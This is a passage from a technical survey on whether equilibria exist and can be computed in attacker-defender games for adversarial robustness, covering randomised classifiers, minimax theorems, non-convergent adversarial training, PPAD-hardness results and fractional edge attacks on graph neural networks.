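Without further rules, the game between attacker and defender can have a trivial pure equilibrium. Suppose the two classes form overlapping bell curves and the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary between them. By symmetry, the best boundary stays where it was, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

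Pinot and colleagues ruled this case out by giving the attacker a small penalty $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, either for each input moved or for the distance moved, and proved that no pure equilibrium then exists. With a penalty for each input moved, the attacker's best reply moves only correctly classified inputs that are close enough to cross the boundary. This leaves a strip on each side of the boundary that contains only inputs from the class the classifier does not predict there, so the defender's best reply is to reverse its predictions in both strips. The original classifier is therefore not a best reply to the attack, and the same reasoning applies to any other classifier.

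The same construction gives their second theorem, that a random mixture can beat any deterministic classifier in this game. The mixture uses the original classifier with probability $\alpha$ and the reversed one with probability $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is larger than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Take $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.8$:

- Against the original classifier alone, moving a correctly classified input from the strip across the boundary gains the attacker 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
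- Against the mixture, the same move gains 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and leaving the input where it is gives an error 20% of the time, for a gain of 0.2. The attacker's best result falls from 0.6 to 0.4.
- The reversed classifier creates new weak spots, because an input from further away can now move into the strip. But this would gain only 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the attacker leaves such inputs alone.

Little of the non-existence proof applies to graphs. The proof depends on a continuous space in which some inputs always lie very close to the boundary, whereas a fixed graph has finitely many nodes and finitely many altered versions. Whether a graph game has a pure equilibrium depends on the graph, the budget and the permitted models. One may well exist, for example, when the budget is too small to change any prediction of some accurate model, but the two-edge game has none.

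### An equilibrium when both sides randomise

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that one exists, at least approximately, in the game without a penalty. The attacker may move each input anywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$, including at random, and the defender may use any probability distribution over models. The loss must be bounded and upper semi-continuous, which means that it never jumps upwards as the attacker moves an input away from a point. The 0-1 loss of an ordinary neural network meets these conditions if ties count as errors.

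Their proof describes an attack by the distribution of altered inputs that it produces, which has three useful consequences. The set of possible attacks is convex, because the attacker can toss a coin between any two of them. It is also compact, because no input can move further than $\varepsilon$. And the expected loss is linear in the attacker's distribution and in the defender's. A minimax theorem by Ky Fan, a relative of Sion's, then shows that the order of the moves makes no difference:

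$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big] \;=\; \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big].$$

Here the defender draws $\theta$ from its distribution $\mu$, and the attacker's distribution $Q$ produces the altered input $x$ with its true label $y$. The inf is the lowest level that the defender can reach or approach. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may have only nearly optimal ones. An exact equilibrium exists if, for instance, the defender randomizes over a finite list of given models.

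This result carries over to edge attacks in a simpler form, because the probability distributions over finitely many graphs always form a convex and compact set. Meunier and colleagues let the attacker alter each input separately, while an attacker on a graph picks one altered graph that affects all nodes together. An equilibrium still exists, because their proof also works for other compact sets of attacks, but this difference affects how much the defender gains from randomising.

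In their experiments on the image dataset CIFAR-10, mixtures of two to four networks were only a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The method they used for neural networks is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, later proved convergence for an idealised version of their own algorithm, in which the players adjust their strategies continuously instead of in steps.

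### Does the defender need to randomise?

Meunier and colleagues motivate randomisation with a small example. One class sits at 0 on a line, and the other is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. One classifier assigns everything left of −½ to the second class, and another does the same for everything right of ½. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every point. If the defender chooses between them by tossing a coin, the error falls from 100% to 75%.

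But a classifier that always answers with the first class is wrong only 50% of the time, whatever the attacker does, so the coin toss helps only because the defender is limited to two poor classifiers.

Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this point in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, showing that for any randomised two-class classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers A, and let each cut-off $t$ define a deterministic rule that answers A when $p(x)$ is above $t$. If an input's true label is B, the attacker fools the randomised classifier with probability equal to the highest $p$ within reach, and fools a cut-off rule if that highest $p$ is above $t$. When $t$ is uniformly random between 0 and 1, these probabilities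 are equal. The argument is similar when the true label is A. The cut-off rules therefore have the same average error under attack as the randomised classifier, so at least one of them is no worse.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, in which the attacker is penalized. An attacker facing a random classifier is penalized even for attempts that fail by chance, but one who knows a deterministic classifier can avoid those penalties by making only attempts that will succeed. On graphs, the cut-off argument requires that the defender be free to use the cut-off rule, which may not correspond to any network in the permitted family. The argument also works for an attack on one node but can fail for an attack on many, because the attacker must then use a single altered graph against all of them. Different nodes may be vulnerable to different graphs, and an attacker who knows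 the cut-off can choose the graph to suit it.

Experimental evidence for randomised defences has also weakened. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a mixture of two networks, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) found that the kind of attack used in such tests is too weak against random mixtures. Under the paper's stronger attack, randomised mixtures were less robust than a single adversarially trained network. This finding concerns the mixtures that people had trained, so it does not contradict the existence theorems.

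*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that mixing classifiers, by choosing one at random from a group, is never less robust on average than using the worst member. A deterministic ensemble, which adds up the members' scores and picks the label with the highest total, has no such guarantee, and the paper constructs a case in which one does worse under attack than every one of its members.

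*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a safer, general procedure for removing the randomness from classifiers that add random noise to their input. The procedure fixes the random draws in advance and keeps the original classifier's performance. This suggests that such classifiers don't depend on fresh, secret randomness at the moment of the attack.

Randomisation also offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the defender draws a new model for each attempt and a fraudster's attack has a 24% chance of success each time. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 94%. The expected loss in the existence theorems covers a single attempt, so a game with repeated attempts needs a different payoff, and its value may be much worse for the defender.

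### A pure equilibrium under locally linear boundaries

Neither player needs to randomise in the game of Pal and Vidal. Both players simultaneously add a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ to an input, and the attacker wins if the label changes. The key assumption is that the boundary between the two classes is flat within $2\varepsilon$ of every input. Pal and Vidal also assume that both players know the data distribution.

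On a flat boundary, the attacker's best move is always to go straight towards it. This is the fast gradient method, which moves the input by the full distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of the classifier's score $f$:

$$a(x) = -\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}(f(x))\,\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert}.$$

The defender's perturbation shifts the input but doesn't change the attacker's best direction. The gradient attack is therefore a best reply to every defence, so the defender only has to find the best shift against that attack.

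Suppose the boundary is at 0 on a line, $\varepsilon$ is 2, and there are two inputs, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at 4. The attacker moves the negative input to 1, where it is misclassified, and the positive input to 2. If the defender then adds −1.5 to both, they end up at −0.5 and 0.5 and are classified correctly. But if there is also a positive input at 1, the attacker moves it to −1. Classifying that input correctly takes a shift of at least 1, while classifying the negative input correctly takes a shift below −1, so no single shift works for both.

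The best shift is the one that protects the largest share of inputs. If several are equally good, the defender can pick among them at random, which is the version of randomised smoothing that Pal and Vidal pair with the gradient attack. Always using the same one works equally well, so the game also has a pure equilibrium. If a successful attack scores 1 and a failed one −1, the attacker's average score is $1-2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the share of inputs that the best shift protects.

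The crucial step fails for edge attacks because adding an edge isn't a small movement along a line, and it changes both the set of neighbours and the degrees by which a GCN divides. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that two edge flips can raise the loss together when each lowers it alone. This would be impossible if the effects of flips added up, as they do in Pal and Vidal's linear model. The linearity assumption is more plausible for small changes to continuous node features, because a GCN with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero) is made up of linear pieces when the edges stay fixed. Even then, every input has to be far enough from the places where the pieces meet.

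### A graph model with provably optimal weights

Convexity can do for some graph models what flat boundaries do for Pal and Vidal. Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, found weights that are provably optimal against a worst-case attacker who can change a fixed number of yes-or-no features, such as the words on linked web pages. Their model isn't a neural network. It gives every possible labelling $y$ of the graph a score, and predicts the labelling with the highest one:

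$$h(w,x,y) \;=\; \sum_{i} w_{y_i}\!\cdot x_i \;+\; \sum_{(i,j)\in E,\; y_i=y_j} e_{y_i}.$$

The first sum measures how well each node's features $x_i$ fit its label. The second runs over the edges and gives a bonus, $e_{y_i} \ge 0$, whenever two linked nodes have the same label. The weights $w$ include these bonuses. In training, the defender solves

$$\min_{w}\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\,\max_{x',\,y}\Big[h(w,x',y) - h(w,x',\hat y) + \Delta(y,\hat y)\Big].$$

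Here $\hat y$ is the true labelling, $x'$ is a permitted set of altered features, and $\Delta$ counts the wrong labels in $y$. The defender wants the true labelling to score higher than every other labelling by a margin, even after the worst permitted change. The constant $C$ sets how heavily failures are penalised.

Torkamani and Lowd turn this min-max problem into a single minimisation. They allow fractional labels and fractional feature changes, which makes the attacker's problem a linear program. The dual of this program is a minimisation with the same optimal value, so they substitute it for the attacker's maximisation. The result is a convex problem that can be solved in polynomial time. They prove that with two labels the attacker's problem always has a whole-number optimal solution, so allowing fractions does not change the optimal value and the defender's weights are exactly optimal.

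As stated, this is a Stackelberg result with the defender as leader, but a Nash equilibrium also exists. The loss is convex in the weights for each fixed attack, and the attacker has finitely many attacks to mix. Sion's theorem therefore gives a Nash equilibrium in which the defender uses Torkamani and Lowd's weights without randomising, although the attacker may have to randomise.

In a longer report with the same title, Torkamani (2013) tested the method on synthetic graphs, political blogs and news articles. At almost every attack strength, it beat both a version that ignored the attacker and one that ignored the links. When there was no attack, preparing for an attacker who could change 20% of the features raised the error by less than one percentage point on two datasets and slightly lowered it on the third. However, the proof uses the margin as the payoff, so the weights may not be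 optimal for the number of misclassified nodes. Even finding the attack that causes the most errors is typically intractable.

The guarantee also excludes edge attacks. The proof requires links that only ever reward matching labels, and letting the attacker add or remove edges breaks this structure. Torkamani expected the resulting problem to be "almost certainly" non-convex. *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks* (Zhou and Vorobeychik, 2020) later handled edge changes by allowing the attacker more options than it really has, including fractional changes to edges. This gives a convex upper bound on the defender's worst-case loss. Minimising the bound produces approximately optimal weights, with a proved limit on the error, but not an exact equilibrium.

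### An optimal attack is only half an equilibrium

The separation principle of Mafi and colleagues gives an exact formula for the best feature attack on a simplified GCN, one without non-linear functions. If the squares of the changes may add up to at most $\gamma$, an optimal attack is

$$\Delta X^{*} \;=\; \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{s\,w_1^{\top}}{\lVert s\rVert}, \qquad s_u = \sqrt{\deg(u)+1}.$$

Here $w_1$ is the combination of features that the network's weights amplify most. The proof treats the graph and the weights separately. Passing a perturbation along the edges of the graph cannot lengthen it, and a perturbation proportional to $s$ keeps its length. The weights then stretch it by at most a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$, and by exactly that factor when it points along $w_1$. The largest possible squared change in the output is therefore $\lambda_1\gamma$.

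This attack is a best reply to fixed weights. An equilibrium would also require the weights to be a best reply to the attack, which the theorem doesn't show. The attacker's payoff here is the change in the network's output, which the defender could reduce to zero by setting all the weights to zero, but the classifier would then be useless. A useful version of the game would therefore have to include accuracy. Mafi and colleagues found that shrinking the weights doesn't help, because it reduces the effect of the attack and the margin between the labels by the same factor.

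The formula is also less reliable for real networks than Mafi and colleagues suggest. A network with a single node is a counterexample to their claim that the simplified problem gives an upper bound on what an attacker can do to a network with ReLU functions. Suppose the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is the absolute value of $x$. Without the ReLU functions the two terms cancel, so the simplified network always outputs zero and the formula predicts that no attack can have any effect. But changing $x$ from 0 to 1 changes the real network's output from 0 to 1.

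Mafi and colleagues use the formula to build a defence. During training, they penalise the network for changing its output under the computed attack or its mirror image, and they recompute the attack after each update because new weights change $w_1$. On Cora, this raised accuracy under their own attack from 16.0% to 41.3% and lowered accuracy without an attack from 82.7% to 82.2%. On PubMed, a larger citation network, accuracy under attack rose only from 40.6% to 42.6%. They didn't test the defence against adaptive attacks in other directions, so even the Cora result may overstate how robust the defence is.

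## Why the proofs stop short for non-convex neural models

A mixed equilibrium exists for every fixed budget of edge changes, but that leaves four questions about neural models:

- Does the game have a pure equilibrium, with one network and one altered graph?
- Does training converge to an equilibrium?
- Can an algorithm compute an equilibrium in a reasonable time?
- Given a network and an attack, can anyone verify that they form an equilibrium?

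A yes to one of these doesn't imply a yes to another, and two very small games are enough to show it.

### No pure equilibrium, even locally

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) shows that a game may have no pure equilibrium, even locally. In its example, the defender picks a number $x$ to minimise $\sin(x+y)$, and the attacker picks $y$ to maximise it. A local Nash equilibrium only has to withstand small changes by either player. Both derivatives must be zero at such a point, which happens only where the payoff is 1 or −1. At 1, the defender can lower the payoff by moving $x$ slightly in either direction, and at −1 the attacker can raise it by moving $y$ in the same way, so the game has no local Nash equilibrium.

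If the defender draws $x$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, the payoff averages 0 whatever the attacker does, because the sine averages 0 over a full period. The attacker can secure 0 in the same way, so these two strategies form a mixed equilibrium and the value of the game is 0. A defender who has to commit to one visible $x$ always loses 1.

In adversarial training the defender does commit first, so Jin and colleagues argue that a local Nash equilibrium is the wrong target. They propose the local minimax point $(x^*, y^*)$ of a payoff $f$. Here $y^*$ must be a local maximum for the attacker, and for every sufficiently small distance $\epsilon$, $x^*$ must be a local minimum of

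$$g_\epsilon(x) = \max_{|y-y^*|\le\epsilon} f(x,y).$$

At a local minimax point, the defender takes into account that the attacker will adjust. For example, let the payoff be $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, where the defender chooses $x$ to minimize it and the attacker chooses $y$ to maximize it. The point $(0,0)$ is not a local Nash equilibrium, because if $y$ stays at 0, the defender gains by moving $x$ in either direction. But the attacker's best reply to any $x$ is $y=2.5x$, which raises the payoff to $5.25x^2$. Moving away from 0 therefore hurts the defender, so $(0,0)$ is a local minimax point.

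Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but Jin and colleagues prove that some smooth payoffs on bounded sets have no local minimax point either. Even when one exists, it may be of little use. In the sine game, every point with payoff 1 is a local minimax point, and 1 is the worst possible payoff for the defender.

Both definitions also leave out distant attacks. Take the payoff $0.2xy-\cos y$, with $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The best single choice for the defender is $x=0$, where the attacker has two equally good replies, $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$. The payoff's slope in $x$ is about 0.63 at the first reply and −0.63 at the second, so the defender's best choice isn't a stationary point (a point where no small move helps to first order) against either one. A defender training against the attack at $\pi$ would push $x$ below 0, and the attack at $-\pi$ would then push it back.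 A robust network may similarly have to balance two very different attacks, and a definition that covers only the area around one of them will miss that balance.

On a graph, a neighbourhood smaller than one edge flip contains only the graph itself, so every graph, including the unaltered one, counts as a local maximum for the attacker. The definitions are useful only if graphs one flip apart count as close, or if continuous weights replace the edges.

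### An equilibrium that gradient steps move away from

Now let the payoff be $xy$. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, and anyone can verify it: if either number is 0, the other player can't change the payoff. Suppose both players follow their gradients at the same time with steps of size 0.1:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t.$$

Squaring and adding shows that $x^2+y^2$ grows by a factor of exactly 1.01 at every step. After 100 steps, the players are $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ times as far from the equilibrium as when they started. With smaller steps, they still spiral outward, but more slowly.

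If the players take turns, so that the attacker responds to the defender's new $x$, the quantity $x^2 - 0.1xy + y^2$ stays constant, so they circle the equilibrium on an ellipse without converging to it or spiralling away. The average of the points they visit still tends to $(0,0)$. In a third rule, the extragradient method, each player computes a trial step and then updates using the gradient at the trial point. This reduces their distance from the equilibrium to about 61% of its starting value in 100 steps. Simultaneous steps therefore fail because of the update rule. The game itself is easy, since its payoff is convex for the defender and concave for the attacker (a function is concave if its negative is convex).

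Jin and colleagues have a more encouraging result for general smooth payoffs. As the ratio of the attacker's step size to the defender's grows without limit, the stable resting points of gradient training become the local minimax points, up to some degenerate cases. They also show that if the defender takes each gradient step against a nearly worst-case attack, training converges to a point where the defender's worst-case loss is nearly stationary, with an error that grows as the attack falls further short of the true maximum. This guarantees convergence for an idealised form of adversarial training, but it requires nearly optimal attacks, and the point reached may be neither an equilibrium nor the most robust network.

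### Adversarial training that keeps reversing itself

The sine game has no pure equilibrium. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a more realistic game that has one, and proved that alternating adversarial training can still fail to reach it.

The linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts class 1 or −1 from the sign of the total. Feature $i$ has a mean of $\mu_i$ in class 1 and $-\mu_i$ in class −1, and the features are independent within each class. The attacker can shift each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. A feature is called non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its connection with the label.

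Take a feature with $\mu = 0.01$ and let $\varepsilon = 0.02$, as in one of their experiments. The players alternate exact best replies:

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, because it is higher in class 1.
2. The attacker shifts it by 0.02 against the label, so its average in class 1 becomes −0.01.
3. The classifier retrains on the shifted data and gives the feature a negative weight.
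4. The attacker now shifts it the other way, and the average in class 1 becomes 0.03.
5. The classifier returns to a positive weight, and the cycle repeats.

If there are enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier never converges.

At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by exactly 0.01. Its average is then 0 in both classes, so it no longer helps tell them apart, and the classifier gives it zero weight. Shifting the feature then has no effect on the classifier's output, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game has this same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features. Alternating training doesn't reach this classifier because the attacker uses the full shift against any non-zero weight, however small.

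Their remedy uses the fact that a linear classifier has a simple formula for the worst attack. They substitute the formula into the defender's loss, which gives

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w\!\cdot\! x + \varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i|\big)\Big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The attack now changes along with the weights. A weight on feature $i$ improves the classifier's margin by $\mu_i w_i$ on average, but the attack reduces the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so a non-robust feature isn't worth using. The problem is also an ordinary convex minimisation, with no separate attack to solve for.

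On synthetic data with about 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time, alternating training was 100% accurate without an attack and 0% accurate under attack. The remedy was 70% accurate in both cases. On images of handwritten 0s and 1s, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for the remedy.

Balcan and colleagues were surprised that the two methods did about equally well when the classifier took only one gradient step per attack, and that alternating training deteriorated as they added steps. Both results follow from the formula, in which the worst attack depends only on the signs of the weights. A tiny change to the weights does not change their signs, so both methods compute the same gradient for the first step. Alternating training deteriorates when it continues to train on an attack that is no longer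 the worst one for the current weights. The non-convergence theorem therefore applies most directly to retraining fully after each attack, and less directly to neural networks trained with a fresh attack before every step.

The remedy is hard to apply to graphs. Mafi and colleagues give a formula for the worst feature attack on a simplified GCN, but no comparable formula exists for edge flips, so the defender would have to search for the worst graph after every update.

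### What averaging can guarantee

The points visited in the $xy$ game circled the equilibrium while their average approached it. No-regret learning turns this into a general method. A player's regret is what the best fixed option would have earned over all rounds so far, minus what the player earned. If average regret falls towards zero, the player has done nearly as well per round as someone who knew that option in advance.

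Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, used this idea against an adversary with a finite list of options. On Cora, an attacker with a budget of one flip has 3,665,278 options. Let the payoff lie between 0 and 1. The attacker uses multiplicative weights, meaning that in round $t$ it picks flip $i$ with probability

$$p_t(i) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s<t} L(G_i,\theta_s)\Big),$$

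where $G_i$ is the graph after that flip, $\theta_s$ is the defender's model in round $s$, and $\eta$ controls how fast the attacker adapts. Flips that have worked well become more likely. The defender then finds the best possible model against this mixture of graphs.

A standard bound says that the attacker's total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\ln m/\eta + \eta T/8$, where $m$ is the number of options. The best choice of $\eta$ gives an average regret of at most

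$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}}.$$

With $m = 3{,}665{,}278$, $\ln m$ is about 15.1, and the average regret falls to 0.05 after about 3,000 rounds with $\eta = 0.2$. (Chen and colleagues state a looser bound, which would require about 12,100 rounds.)

Low regret brings average play close to equilibrium. Let $A$ be the average payoff over all rounds. Since the defender used a best reply in every round, no single model could bring the payoff below $A$ against the average of the attacker's mixtures. Since the attacker's regret is at most 0.05, no single flip could earn more than $A + 0.05$ against a model drawn at random from the 3,000. The two players' gains from switching away from average play therefore add up to at most 0.05.

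The number of rounds grows slowly with the budget. With two flips, the attacker has 6.7 trillion options but needs only about 5,900 rounds. However, the attacker has to evaluate every option in each round. With one flip, this takes about 11 billion evaluations in total, which is a lot of computation but conceivable. With two flips, it takes about 40 quadrillion.

The defender ends up with thousands of models and has to draw one at random. Averaging the models' weights can't replace the random draw, but Chen and colleagues show that averaging their outputs can if the loss is convex in the model's output, as the usual training loss is. The resulting ensemble does at least as well as the random draw against every attack. This guarantee doesn't extend to the number of misclassified nodes, which isn't a convex loss.

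Nobody can compute the defender's best reply for a neural network, because it requires the globally best weights against a mixture of millions of graphs, and training is not guaranteed to find them. The method tolerates small failures, since if training always came within 0.02 of the best possible loss, the final gap would be at most 0.07 instead of 0.05. But there is no practical way to measure how far a trained network is from the best one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for neural networks and assume that training gets within a constant factor of the optimum. Their method outperformed simpler ones in recognising corrupted images of handwritten digits, which is evidence that it is useful, but not that it reached an equilibrium.

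### How hard a local equilibrium is to compute

Suppose the players settle for much less, namely a pair of strategies that neither can improve by more than $\epsilon$ with a move of length at most $\delta$. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, showed that the difficulty depends on how $\delta$ compares with $\epsilon$:

- If $\delta$ is small enough, every pair qualifies, because the payoff can't change by $\epsilon$ over such a short distance.
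- If $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{2\epsilon/L}$, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, a qualifying pair always exists.
- If $\delta$ is about as large as the whole set of strategies, there may be no such pair, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard.

The guarantee in the middle case allows a tolerance, so it doesn't contradict the sine game. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, any point where the sine is 1 qualifies, because a move of 0.1 lowers the payoff by only 0.005.

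Finding a qualifying pair in the middle case is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD are like finding the end of a path in an enormous network of one-way links, where each node has at most one link in and one link out. Given the start of a path, an end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is also PPAD-complete, and few researchers expect a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

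Daskalakis and colleagues also proved, without relying on any such belief, that an algorithm may need exponentially many queries if it can learn about the payoff only through its value and gradient at chosen points. Minimising a single non-convex loss to a comparable local standard, however, takes a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. With two opponents, as in the two-edge game, the same payoffs can recur along a path of improving moves, and Daskalakis and colleagues explain that the payoffs then don't indicate how far away the end of the path is.

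These proofs required coupled constraints, where the choices open to one player depend on what the other has chosen. They therefore did not cover edge attacks on a trained model, where the attacker's budget is the same whatever weights the defender picks. The complexity of this uncoupled case, called product constraints, remained open for more than five years.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, settled the question by proving that the problem is also PPAD-hard with product constraints. Many earlier hardness proofs for games made one player imitate the other. That fails in a zero-sum game, because whenever one player gains by staying close, the other gains by moving away. The 2020 proof used coupled constraints to keep the players close. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead let them separate and built two known PPAD-hard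 problems into the payoff. The players' positions encode a solution to one problem if they separate where the construction intends, and a solution to the other if they stay close together where they shouldn't.

Three stronger results followed within the year:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that the exponential number of queries is also unavoidable under product constraints, even for an algorithm with unlimited computing time between queries.
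- *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), shows that PPAD-hardness holds for payoffs whose terms multiply at most two variables, with each variable in at most three terms. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on elaborate payoff functions.
- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, found that difficulty remains when each player controls a single number. Any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ queries, so each extra decimal place of accuracy multiplies the work by about three. They also proved the problem hard for CLS, a smaller class than PPAD that includes finding stationary points by gradient descent.

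These are all worst-case results. They show that no fast method works for every smooth payoff, though some of them assume that the complexity classes involved contain problems with no fast algorithm. Nobody has shown that the payoff of a GCN trained on Cora is one of the hard cases.

### Cases that remain tractable

Algorithms can find stationary points in polynomial time if the payoff is concave for the attacker, even when it is non-convex for the defender. Some graph games can take this form if the attacker chooses probabilities $p_i$ over the permitted graphs. The expected payoff is then $\sum_i p_i L(G_i,\theta)$, which is linear in the probabilities and therefore concave. With one edge flip on Cora, the attacker has 3.7 million probabilities to set. This is a large problem, but it may still be feasible if the network uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

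The result is close to an equilibrium only on the attacker's side. Because the payoff is linear in the attacker's probabilities, an attacker who can't gain from a small adjustment can't gain from a large one either, so the attacker's mixture is close to a true best reply. The defender's weights are only stationary, and much better weights may exist. For small budgets, the remaining obstacle is therefore again training the defender to a global optimum. With larger budgets, there are also too many graphs to list.

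The defender's half of the problem can also be solved for some networks. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that alternating gradient steps reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, with high probability, when each player is a sufficiently wide two-layer network with random starting weights. The game must be convex-concave in the networks' outputs, though it isn't in their weights. When the networks are wide enough, their weights stay close to their starting values, and small weight changes can still move the outputs in any needed direction, so training can use the game's convex-concave structure in the outputs. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

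Adversarial training on graphs doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. In the theorem, each player's network produces its own output, and the two outputs interact through a simple product. In a graph game, the attacker's edges pass through the defender's network, which multiplies them by its weights and applies non-linear functions. The theorem still shows that a non-convex game can be solvable, and that the worst-case results need not apply to every neural network.

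### Checking a candidate

Verifying that training has reached an equilibrium takes two checks. The first is that no permitted graph does more damage to the network than the proposed attack. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) addresses this question for individual predictions, testing whether a prediction stays the same for every graph within a budget of edge insertions and deletions. With a budget of one edge change on Cora, a computer can try all 3,665,278 graphs. For larger budgets, a robustness certificate can sometimes settle the question without listing the graphs.

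An equilibrium also requires that no other weights would do better against the attacker's mixture. This is easy to prove if the network's worst-case loss is close to zero, because the loss can't be negative. But if the worst-case loss is 0.3, a proof would have to show that no choice of weights gets far below 0.3 against that mixture. That amounts to proving that a non-convex training run found a global minimum, which nobody can do in practice for a network of ordinary size. So even a perfect certificate against attacks covers only the attacker's side of the equilibrium.

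### The error from treating edges as fractions

The theorems about gradient steps assume strategies that can change continuously. To use gradients on graphs, attackers treat edges as partly present and then round to whole edges, as Xu and colleagues did. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) justifies this shortcut by treating the original problem as NP-hard because it resembles the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items within a weight limit). The paper proves that if each flip is made with probability equal to its fractional value, the average of the rounded flips equals the fractional solution.

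But the average damage can differ from the damage at the average. A small example with the one-step GCN shows the error. The target paper's own features fit topics A and B equally. It has two neighbours about A, each with ten neighbours of its own. The attacker can add one edge and is considering two papers about B, each with one existing neighbour.

| Edges added to the two B papers | Weight of A neighbours | Weight of B neighbours | Prediction |
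|---|---|---|---|
| One whole edge | 0.302 | 0.289 | A |
| Half an edge to each | 0.302 | 0.316 | B |
| Two whole edges | 0.270 | 0.516 | B, but over budget |

Adding two half edges uses the same budget as adding one whole edge, but it changes the prediction, while adding either whole edge alone does not. Splitting the edge helps because each B paper's degree rises by only a half, so the GCN divides that paper's contribution by a smaller number. Rounding the half edges at random changes the prediction only when it adds both edges, which happens a quarter of the time and exceeds the budget. It adds one edge half the time and no edge the remaining quarter.

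The fractional problem allows whole edges as well as fractional ones, so its true optimum is at least as damaging as the best real attack. A rounded solution within the budget is a real attack, so it is at most as damaging as the best one. Together, these would give upper and lower limits on the damage from the best real attack. But gradient methods usually find only a local optimum of the fractional problem, as *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges for its own attack, which keeps the flips with the largest values. A local optimum doesn't provide the upper limit, so only the lower one remains.

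Rounding earlier causes a different error. If an attacker rounds after every gradient step, an edge whose value rises from 0 to 0.2 goes back to 0, so small increases never add up to a new edge. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) avoids this by rounding only at the end.

Another approach adds random noise and pushes each value towards 0 or 1 by an amount that depends on a temperature setting. *Beyond Homophily* (2026), which studies attacks that reconstruct a graph's edges, explains that high temperatures give useful gradients but a biased picture of the graph, and that lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradients less useful. For example, an edge with a value of 0.6 at temperature 1 has a value of 0.98 at temperature 0.1. At 0.01 the value is practically 1 and its gradient is almost zero.

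Researchers can reduce the error by drawing several whole graphs from the fractional solution and testing each one. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) does this and keeps the graph on which the model performs worst. The result is a real attack with a correctly measured effect, but a stronger one may exist outside the sample.

Fractional edges also change the game. A mixed strategy that adds an edge half the time averages the losses on two real graphs, whereas an edge with weight 0.5 produces one loss on a graph that can't occur. The average is linear in the attacker's probabilities, but the loss on the fractional graph is generally neither linear nor concave in the edge weights. Relaxing the edges therefore replaces a list of trillions of graphs with a few million edge weights, but it gives up the concavity that made the attacker's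 side tractable. Even a proof that training had reached an equilibrium of the relaxed game wouldn't establish one for the original game.

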